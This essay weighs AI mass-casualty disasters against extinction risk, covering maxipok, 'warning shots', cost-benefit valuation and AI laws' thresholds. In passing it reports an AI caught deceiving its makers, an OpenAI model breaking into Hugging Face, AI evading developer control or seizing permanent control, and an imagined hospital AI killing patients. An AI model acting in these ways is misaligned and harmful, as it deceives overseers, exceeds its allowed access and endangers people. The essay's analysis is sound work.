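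*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the same approach, citing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in an account of systemic existential risk from incremental AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes that account as one in which people lose influence over key social systems as AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields. This could happen without a mass-casualty event, so the argument doesn't have to include anyone's death as a step.

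Deaths are much more closely tied to the argument in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which asks how smaller wars could lead to a war between great powers. When rival great powers back opposite sides in a regional war, they have often been able to deny their involvement and restrain the forces they support. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions make both harder, and fabricated media can undermine communication in a crisis. According to the paper, AI raises the risk of escalation by existing routes but does not create new ones. It treats the claim that small wars can lead to large ones as uncontroversial, but the size of the effect as much less clear.

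An invented example shows what follows from using this second link in the chain as a measure of value. Suppose a civil war would kill 300,000 people and raise the chance of a great-power war by one in 1,000, and that a great-power war would raise the probability of extinction by one in 50. The civil war then has a δ of one in 50,000. With an L of 10¹⁶, its escalation value is 200 billion lives, more than 600,000 times the number it would kill. Its deaths would add almost nothing to the case for preventing it, even though extinction is two unlikely steps away.

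Other authors include smaller harms without linking them to extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It argues that typical research questions, such as whether a system withstands inputs designed to fool it, have no deep connection to catastrophe, so a definition requiring one would arbitrarily exclude much of what safety researchers already do. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes that harms which build up through repeated everyday use deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do". Neither argument depends on the value of δ, so both would hold even if the harms had no effect on extinction. They leave open how much money should go to preventing each kind of harm.

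### Counting other effects on the far future

Extinction is only one way for a disaster to affect the far future. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research organisation, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that people who care about the long term should count others too, and should therefore reject maxipok. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the same time or money. P is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K is the expected value of the world if none does. The overall impact of the action then has two parts:

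overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The term (Pₓ − P_b)K_b is the existential impact, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The term Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact counts.

In their example, small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If the future without the government is worth 100 units when humanity survives, the government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5. Following Maxipok would mean choosing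 the government, although it makes the expected future four units worse. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent.

Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because an action could then do little except move humanity from the bad group to the good one. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide in this way. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect such a division:

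- Good societies might converge on the best one. They answer that a dictator who lived for ever could learn what was right and not care.
- Value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would come close to. They reply that badness seems to have no floor, so bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. They are undecided about this, but point out that rival groups might divide the resources of space, so that the total would depend on how much each group controlled.

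Someone could also defend maxipok by claiming that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. But MacAskill and Assadi think "lock-in", a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking them for changes. Groups that settled distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. Earlier events could affect what gets locked in. For example, a dictator might use ten years in power to secure twenty more and still be ruling when such AI arrives.

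This is a good argument against the escalation-only position, and it comes from a leading defender of longtermism. A disaster with a δ of zero could still matter greatly if it helped that dictator. Suppose the influenza pandemic that kills ten million people could not cause extinction, but had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a permanent regime that halved the value of the future. With an L of 10¹⁶, this effect would be as bad as losing five billion lives. Fewer disasters would then have no long-run importance, which weakens the contingency complaint in practice.

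Calling mass catastrophes risk factors does not change the victims' standing. In the formula their deaths fall under trajectory impact, since K covers everything that happens if humanity avoids catastrophe, and ten million deaths lower K by one part in a billion. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to concentrate on "grand challenges", events around which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, or ten trillion lives on Bostrom's figure. Parfit's comparison includes a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity. If humanity then fully recovered, the deaths would lower the value of the future by about one part in 1.3 million, so the war could qualify as a grand challenge only through its effects on what came afterwards.

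Forethought addresses the argument to altruists who give equal weight to people at all times, so the argument neither rules out nor supports a separate duty to people alive now. In the vaccine example, the planners would also compare other long-run effects, such as which region's collapse was more likely to bring a dictator to power. The woman in the remote region would get the vaccine if her region's was, but the danger to her own life would still have almost no influence on the decision.

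## What if a mass-casualty event would make extinction less likely?

The disasters considered so far either raise the probability of extinction or leave it unchanged, but a disaster could also lower it, for instance by frightening governments into guarding against something worse. The value of prevention is D + δL, the deaths prevented plus the escalation value. If a disaster would lower the probability of extinction, δ is negative, and the escalation value is a reason to let the disaster happen.

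### How small a fall is enough

Suppose the invented disaster, which kills ten million people, also lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10,000. If L is 10¹⁶, preventing the disaster saves ten million lives but loses an expected trillion. The net value of prevention is then minus 999,990,000,000 lives, so the disaster counts as good on balance. If L is the eight billion people now alive, prevention loses only 800,000 expected lives, for a net gain of 9.2 million.

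The break-even figures are the same as for a rise in extinction risk, so the fall has to exceed one in a billion if L is 10¹⁶, or 1 in 800 if L is eight billion.

The smaller the disaster, the smaller the fall in extinction risk needed to offset its deaths. This is a problem even for people who ignore future generations. When L is eight billion, a disaster that kills 5,000 people breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 1.6 million. Someone might think that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that 5,000 deaths would shock governments into passing laws that cut the chance to 9.9 per cent. On those beliefs, the disaster would save eight million expected lives.

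Someone who adds the two values at least counts the 5,000 deaths against the disaster. On the escalation-only position, the deaths themselves don't count, so the disaster is welcome if it lowers the probability of extinction at all.

### Bostrom's remark and the talk of warning shots

Bostrom himself raises this possibility in the last paragraph of the main text of his 2013 paper. He writes that a major non-existential catastrophe may at some point give "a boost" to the cause of reducing existential risk, because it would show how precarious humanity's condition is. He calls this the "worst possible way for our minds to be concentrated", and thinks the chance of it happening over several decades is not negligible.

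He doesn't say that total risk would fall, or that anyone should welcome the disaster. His phrase "worst possible way" makes little sense unless the deaths count for something, which fits his caveat that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. But if the boost left humanity safer, then under maxipok alone a world that had suffered such a disaster would rank above one that had not.

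Some people who work on AI safety expect a disaster of this kind, which they call a warning shot, to help. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the head of a leading AI company had told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, because it would make governments regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Gardels (2026), in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes Russell as saying the executive thought governments would otherwise not step in until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell did not name him. By Russell's account, the executive was ranking the futures he thought likely, which is not quite the same as hoping for one of them.

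Others do hope for a warning shot, at least in private. The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2026) writes in *Warning Shots* that many people have told him they do, and calls this "grim". In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) writes that she has lost count of the people on her own side who have told her "we just have to hope for warning shots". Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI systems. She calls the hope callous and says she will never share it, though a warning shot might be expected to help her campaign.

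The hope that a mass-casualty event would make extinction less likely seems to come up mostly in conversation. Published work usually advises preparing for such an event. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* (2026) argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to assume that no visible failure would come before the fatal one, and complains that almost nobody is working out what to do if one does.

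### Would a warning shot work?

Some disasters have made people safer. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) give the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies could not learn in this way, because they retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

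People also have to recognise the event as a warning. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment, decides that its patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. Hospitals would report the deaths separately at first, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have moved on. She points to a milder case that has already happened. Before ChatGPT, she says, people in AI safety agreed that an AI caught deceiving its makers would be a reason to shut everything down. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic found something very like this, experts argued about whether it counted.

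The AI-assisted pandemic would be a poor warning for similar reasons. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a useful warning shot, including that people blame AI for the harm, that they turn against further AI development, and that it happens while there is still time to act. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza began, and a designed virus might carry no sign that AI had helped. Governments would probably use AI to fight the pandemic, which would be an argument for building more AI. A severe pandemic might also exhaust governments while AI companies carried on at nearly full speed. The pandemic would then raise the probability of extinction, which some people expect it to lower.

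Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Covid-19. They think the mere possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, and the question had become more partisan.

Shocks can also produce a strong response to the wrong thing. Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, compares the hope for a warning to the French reaction to German rearmament. France saw the danger, worked harder on the Maginot Line fortifications, and lost in 1940 to an army that went around them. Leicht expects the first AI scandal to settle political positions for a long time, and that scandal might be about faked videos. Bostrom similarly worries that governments could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or an oppressive security apparatus,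 and so increase existential risk.

Leicht adds that good safeguards may stop careless and amateur misuse, so that the first serious attack comes from a determined, well-funded group. Anyone relying on small disasters as warnings would therefore have to count those safeguards as a drawback, because preventing the early harm also prevents the warnings.

Stefan Torges, however, said in a comment on Elmore's essay that there is some support in political science for the idea that policy changes in bursts after shocks. He thinks the release of ChatGPT was one such shock, though little of the resulting policy lasted. The release killed nobody, and Elmore counts it as the warning that made her change careers.

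Krueger also thinks deaths are unnecessary to make politicians act. He cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and argues that politicians will act once they see that AI could kill them too. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose danger governments grasped before anyone had set one off. The comparison is awkward because the disarmament proposals he mentions came after the mass-casualty events at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the disarmament did not happen.

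I would not expect a warning shot to reduce extinction risk much without a great deal of preparation beforehand. But if L is 10¹⁶, even a fall in that risk of two in a billion would outweigh ten million deaths.

### Tomasik on the two directions

Brian Tomasik's essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) is the fullest attempt to weigh the effects of disasters in both directions. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering. He mostly sets extinction aside and judges a disaster by whether it would make people more or less likely to cooperate in building very capable AI.

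He thinks disasters would mostly do harm, because they make war more likely. Every nuclear weapons programme he considers grew out of international conflict, from the Manhattan Project to Pakistan's after its 1971 war with India. A war or a cold war could similarly push states into a reckless race to build AI. He also thinks the present is humane by historical standards, so a disaster large enough to reset civilisation would be a gamble with more to lose than to gain.

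Tomasik then lists possible benefits of a disaster. Shared danger can unite enemies. In a 1954 summer camp experiment, two hostile groups of boys began to cooperate when they had to solve a problem that affected both. States founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another. A poorer world might develop technology more slowly and have more time to think about it. But he calls it extremely speculative to hope that a disaster might work like a vaccination. He thinks it generally more likely that one harm leads to another, as the First World War led to the Second.

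In 2013 he concluded that preventing catastrophes was probably good, even for someone who cared only about suffering. In a note added in 2015 he was less hopeful. He thought some disasters, such as a deliberately released virus, had a real chance of killing everyone, and he fears that a surviving humanity would spread suffering into space. He therefore no longer supported work to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI.

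So whether the effect on extinction risk counts for or against preventing a mass-casualty event depends on values as well as facts. Tomasik could agree with Bostrom about how much a pandemic would raise the probability of extinction and still count that rise as a benefit, because he expects the future to contain so much suffering.

### Is the direction too uncertain to act on?

Someone who cares only about escalation value can reply that real disasters do make extinction more likely. Beckstead judged that the damage from a catastrophe would outweigh any benefits, and Tomasik's doubts about vaccination support the same conclusion. This reply is reasonable for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions, but much weaker for a small, frightening accident with an AI system. Anyone who gives it also accepts that the deaths would not matter if the evidence suggested that disasters make extinction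 less likely.

A more cautious reply is that nobody can tell which way the effect goes, so planners should leave it out. That is hard to do, because a tiny difference in probability can outweigh the deaths from the disaster itself. Suppose a disaster that kills ten million people would change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, but we don't know in which direction. If L is 10¹⁶, then by this arithmetic a planner should let the disaster happen if she thinks the chance that it lowers the probability of extinction is more than 50.005 per cent. She would be deciding whether ten million people die based on a difference from even odds that no one can detect.

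She could refuse to count effects she can't estimate, which seems sensible. But if the effect on extinction is too uncertain to be a reason for allowing the disaster, it is also too uncertain to be the main reason for preventing it, and the escalation argument loses its first premise.

One reply is that direct value breaks the tie. If δ is left out, the decision depends on D, and ten million deaths are ample reason to act. This is a good reply, but it relies on the deaths mattering for their own sake. Someone who counts only escalation value can't use it, and would be left with no reason to prevent the disaster at all. Someone who adds the two values and accepts an L of 10¹⁶ can use it only while her estimate of δ is within one in a billion of zero.

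### Duties to the people in danger

An engineer discovers the fault in Elmore's imaginary hospital system before it has killed anyone, and she can repair it. If she doesn't, 5,000 patients will die, and she correctly believes that the scandal would lead to laws that cut the probability of extinction by one in 1,000. Even if L is only the eight billion people now alive, leaving the fault unrepaired has the higher expected value, because repairing it would save 5,000 lives but lose eight million in expectation.

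Almost everyone would say that she must repair it. One explanation is that she has a duty to the patients that the sum does not measure. They have a claim on her, in Broome's sense, and they keep it even though their deaths would be useful. The objection about treating people merely as means was hard to make against officials who stop a pandemic, but it fits this case well, because her plan needs the patients to die. Without their deaths there would be no scandal.

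This reply holds for any δ and any L, but it gives up the idea that only extinction matters. It also goes further than reserving a budget for preventing deaths. A foundation with such a budget would pay for the repair, but its staff who worked on extinction might still see the repair as a setback. Under this reply, they would have a duty not to obstruct it.

A donor choosing between flood defences and AI safety has a weaker duty to the people on the flood plain than the engineer does. The engineer is responsible for dealing with the fault, and most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Duties therefore rule out causing a disaster to reduce extinction risk, or allowing one that one is responsible for preventing, more firmly than they determine how to divide money.

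Tomasik offers a reason not to support catastrophes that even people who hold the escalation-only position can accept. If catastrophes turned out to improve the future, he writes, "we should never support them", because so many other people care deeply about preventing them. He argues that showing such contempt for those people's concerns would be a poor way to get along in society, and that there would be other ways to improve the future that everyone could support. This is sound practical advice, since a movement that let people die to make a point would probably, and deservedly, lose the public's trust.

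But this reason protects the patients only through what other people would think, so most of it would disappear if the engineer could be sure that nobody would ever learn that she had known. A strict rule against such exceptions would work better, since people who think they have found a justified one are usually wrong. An engineer who counts only escalation value could also adopt that rule, and it would probably lead her to repair the fault. Her reason for saving the patients would then be that engineers are bad at predicting politics.

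### Hoping for a disaster and permitting one

A last reply is that hoping for an event is different from permitting it. A man waiting for a heart transplant knows that he will live only if someone else dies. Few people would blame him for hoping that a heart becomes available, but they would blame him if he saw a motorcyclist riding towards a broken bridge and kept quiet.

Hoping and permitting do differ, but the difference on its own doesn't explain why he has to shout. Explaining that requires a duty to the motorcyclist, or at least the view that the motorcyclist's death would be bad in itself. Someone who counts only escalation value can say that hoping and permitting are different acts with different consequences, but she can't explain why she should prevent what she is right to hope for, unless preventing it also serves her aim.

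Hoping for a warning shot can also be criticized. The patient's hope for a heart is tolerable because he would much prefer one obtained without harm to anyone, and would be sorry about the donor. A person who wants a warning shot can feel the same way, and she has a reason to if she counts the deaths as well as the extinction risk. She should then want a warning without victims, which a demonstration or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might provide. On the escalation-only position, a harmless warning and a lethal one would be equally good if they lowered the risk equally.

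Elmore hopes that if a disaster comes, people will understand it. She thinks this depends on persuading the public of the danger beforehand, which she would be doing anyway to prevent a disaster.

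## Can preventing AI mass-casualty events be justified by the deaths alone?

A planner who wanted to prevent disasters only for the sake of the people they would kill would need to know only the number of deaths, the chance of the disaster and the cost of reducing that chance. She could ignore most of the hard questions, such as how many people might live in the next billion years and whether a disaster would raise or lower the probability of extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that these three figures are enough to show that governments should spend far more than they do on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

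### The cost-benefit argument

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley wrote the chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, and much of its advice is for longtermists. But they think the usual longtermist argument, that extinction would prevent an enormous number of happy lives, is a poor guide for a democratic government. One reason is that many voters do not believe that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. Another is that anyone who accepts the argument should be willing to impose extreme burdens on people alive now for tiny reductions in existential risk.

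Their own argument has six steps.

1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. None has ever happened, so Shulman and Thornley cannot count past cases and rely mainly on published estimates.
2. From Ord they take a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one.
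3. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 per cent for the next one.
4. The world will probably have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so at least five people in nine would die. An average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
5. For less than 400 billion dollars, the US government could cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 of a percentage point.
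6. That cut is worth more to Americans than it costs.

The sixth step uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies rely on to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that add up to one expected death prevented. If 10,000 people would each pay 700 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is 7 million dollars.

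Shulman and Thornley value each life at 7 million dollars, the bottom of the official range for 2021. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Because the government would spend the money before it saved the lives, they discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years. The discounted benefit is 646 billion dollars, and the cost is 400 billion. About four-fifths of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if the government ignored everyone born later.

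They chose these inputs to be cautious, and think the measures would more likely cut the risk by half a percentage point. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

### How much rests on the risk estimates?

The fifth step has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have.

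With cautious inputs, the measures break even if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If Ord's estimates are right, that means removing about a thirtieth of the decade's risk. If the true risk is ten times lower, the measures would have to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. If it is more than thirty times lower, they would cost more than they are worth even if they removed all of it. The conclusion can therefore hold even if Ord's rough estimates are much too high.

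AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and Ord's figure for it is poorly suited to estimating deaths. It covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including one in which AI systems take permanent control and leave most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. They also err in the other direction by adding nothing for pandemics that would kill billions without ending humanity's future. If we leave AI out, the decade's risk falls to about 0.8 per cent, and the measures would have to remove about a thirteenth of it.

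Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly 320 billion dollars of spending. About 300 billion of that is for pandemics, and would pay for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. Work on AI safety and governance might cost up to 10 billion.

That work therefore needs its own test. By the same cautious calculation, $10 billion would be well spent if it cut the probability of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Someone could accept this even if she thought Ord's estimate for AI was many times too high. She would only have to believe that the research does some good, and nobody has measured whether it does.

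### Disasters that kill millions or thousands

The threshold of 5 billion deaths excludes every disaster in history and the AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million people, but cost-benefit analysis has no such minimum. In the hypothetical disaster that kills 10 million people, cutting the probability by one percentage point saves 100,000 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million per life for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the reduction is worth $1.42 trillion before any discount for delay. The same reduction in the probability of the AI-assisted pandemic is worth $7.1 trillion.

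These sums are calculated as if every victim were American. If the ten million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4 per cent of the dead would be Americans. A US government that counted only its own citizens would then value the cut at about 59 billion dollars, which is still nearly twenty times the roughly 3 billion dollars the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019.

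Counting this way raises a new version of the complaint about unequal standing. The woman in the remote region who lost the vaccine would fare no better with an American planner who gave foreign lives no value. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreigners, and point out that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. The argument from deaths allows a planner to count foreign lives, but the official method usually leaves them out.

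One of Shulman and Thornley's footnotes gives the best evidence that the argument applies to smaller events. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Two economists put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars, so reducing the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth 32 billion dollars a year. The pandemic measures on Shulman and Thornley's list would cost about 30 billion dollars a year, so that reduction alone would pay for them, even if they did not help against anything worse than Covid-19.

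That margin is narrow. But Shulman and Thornley expect a larger reduction, and the 16 trillion figure is based on an assumed 625,000 American deaths, about half the number officials later confirmed. The calculation also uses the observed frequency of a kind of disaster that has happened before, so it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented one.

No such record exists for disasters caused by AI, so a planner has to guess both how likely one is and how much a given measure would help. Errors in these guesses matter less here than in the escalation argument. If she believes a measure would cut the probability of the ten-million-death disaster by one percentage point, and the true figure is a tenth of that, the measure is worth 142 billion dollars instead of 1.42 trillion, and would still be worth buying for 10 billion. In the escalation argument, if L is 10¹⁶, an error of a few parts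 in a billion about the effect on extinction can decide whether preventing the disaster is good or bad.

The method justifies less spending to prevent smaller disasters. A one-percentage-point reduction in the probability of an AI accident that kills 5,000 people is worth $710 million, and the same reduction for an accident that kills 50 is worth about $7 million. A regulator might reasonably spend these amounts, or ask a company to.

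### What AI laws count

Lawmakers have also had to decide how bad an AI disaster must be before special rules apply. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced AI models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws).

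The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law's opening findings don't explain the final number, but it is roughly consistent with the value officials place on a life. At $14.2 million per life, a billion dollars equals about 70 lives.

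The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same test, and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The Senate's website gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 the act is law but not yet in force. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California has added laws about AI auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that none requires a company to undergo an audit.

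The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" by its significant effect on the EU market, without setting a minimum number of deaths. That effect can come from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose AI can use to comply with the Act. Under the code, a company has to report even one death if its model led to it.

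| Rules | Harm that counts | Time limit for reporting an incident | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, excluding lost share value | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force from 1 January 2027 |
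| EU code of practice | Significant harm, with no minimum number of deaths | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, under the AI Act |

None of these rules justifies its threshold by the chance that a disaster could lead to extinction. California's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction. The closest match to the escalation argument is a recital of the AI Act, cited in the code, about events that set off a chain reaction. The worst result it describes is harm to an entire city, field of activity or community.

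Lawmakers may still have had extinction in mind. Biological weapons and loss of control are the dangers that most worry people in existential-risk studies, and a rule based only on deaths would probably look different. If an AI system's bad medical advice killed 10,000 patients in separate cases, California's definition would not cover it, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. In a cost-benefit analysis, those deaths would count as much as 10,000 deaths on one day.

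The American laws also set no standard for how safe a model must be. They require the largest companies to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and to report incidents. The threshold of 50 people therefore determines which dangers a company has to plan for, but not how much anyone should spend on preventing them.

### Why extinction would be bad for the people it kills

People who reject the longtermist argument can still think extinction would be terrible. Finneron-Burns, whose view Cremer and Kemp cite, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She assesses these using contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She concludes that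 only the pain, deaths and trauma of existing people count, because people who never exist cannot reject anything and civilisation is not a person.

On this view, extinction is bad for the same kinds of reason as a pandemic that kills fifty million, and is worse mainly because it affects more people. In Parfit's comparison, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity would then be larger than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. How humanity died out would also matter a great deal. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody would die early, and the only possible wrong would be the last generation's distress.

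Contractualism supports preventing mass-casualty events for the sake of their victims, but it does not support Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic. Contractualists usually compare individuals' objections one by one, and many refuse to add up small benefits to many people. On this view, a person whom an AI-assisted pandemic would kill has a much stronger complaint than a taxpayer asked to pay a little more to prevent it, and reaching that conclusion does not require putting a price on a life.

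*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) replies to Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who both deny that preventing births is what makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that possible future people may have a claim to exist. If so, a person could care about the size of the future without being a utilitarian. But that claim might be much weaker than a living person's claim not to be killed, and reaching an L of 10¹⁶ would take a further argument.

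### Where the two justifications part

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a "strong longtermist policy", which treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. The best ways to reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, are also cheap ways to save people alive today, so both policies would fund them. Beyond these, each further measure achieves less than the one before.

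They use pathogens to illustrate the diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Whichever measure comes first cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but the second cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

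A strong longtermist and someone who counts only deaths would still spend some money differently. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as a nuclear war that destroys humanity's future, so preventing nuclear war ranks higher for the person who counts only deaths. The longtermist would move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics, unless she thought the indirect effects of a nuclear war were large. She would also build refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

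Shulman and Thornley would justify government spending on refuges by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice has done something similar, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

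Counting future generations, rather than only deaths, shifts weight from AI disasters that are fairly likely and would kill some people to those that could kill everyone. Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars on one of two projects. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cut the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million people by one in 1,000, which saves 50,000 expected lives. Research on controlling AI systems would cut the chance that they kill everyone by one in 200,000, which saves 40,000 expected lives if we count only the eight billion people now alive.

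The government would choose the screening, by a small margin. But if L is 10¹⁶, the research is worth fifty billion lives, and the screening only about a billion, even if the pandemic would raise the probability of extinction by one in 10,000. The government has to choose only if it can afford just one project. Both are worth many times their cost on the deaths alone, so a government that funded everything worth its price would fund both. This is the best support for Shulman and Thornley's claim that the two policies would be similar. They don't put a number on "almost as much", and the claim would fail if the most effective measures were also very expensive.

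Slowing down AI development could be such a measure. Shulman and Thornley say that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for diseases, and for AI this loss could be large. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. If the delay also cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point, it would save eighty million expected lives among people now alive, and would be justified under both policies. If it cut the probability by only a twentieth of a point, it would save four million, and someone who counted only the living would oppose the delay. With an L of 10¹⁶, the same cut would save five trillion expected lives.

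Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments beyond what cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own moral concerns would support. They say longtermists should respect other citizens' preferences, and that people who fear longtermists would sacrifice the present will stop listening to them. A longtermist who was sure of the five trillion lives would find that commitment very hard to keep.

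## Does concern about extinction reduce concern for nearer victims?

The complaint about priority is that too few resources go to catastrophes humanity would survive. Part of this complaint is that people who start to worry about extinction will care less about people in danger now, but they might instead come to care more about both. Researchers have tested this mostly by surveying the public, which gives only indirect evidence of what funders and governments do.

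### Parfit's comparison, put to the public

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about which of his two differences is greater. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible.

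Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Usually, more than four-fifths of them ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, and these participants then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 per cent of people dying and everyone dying as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

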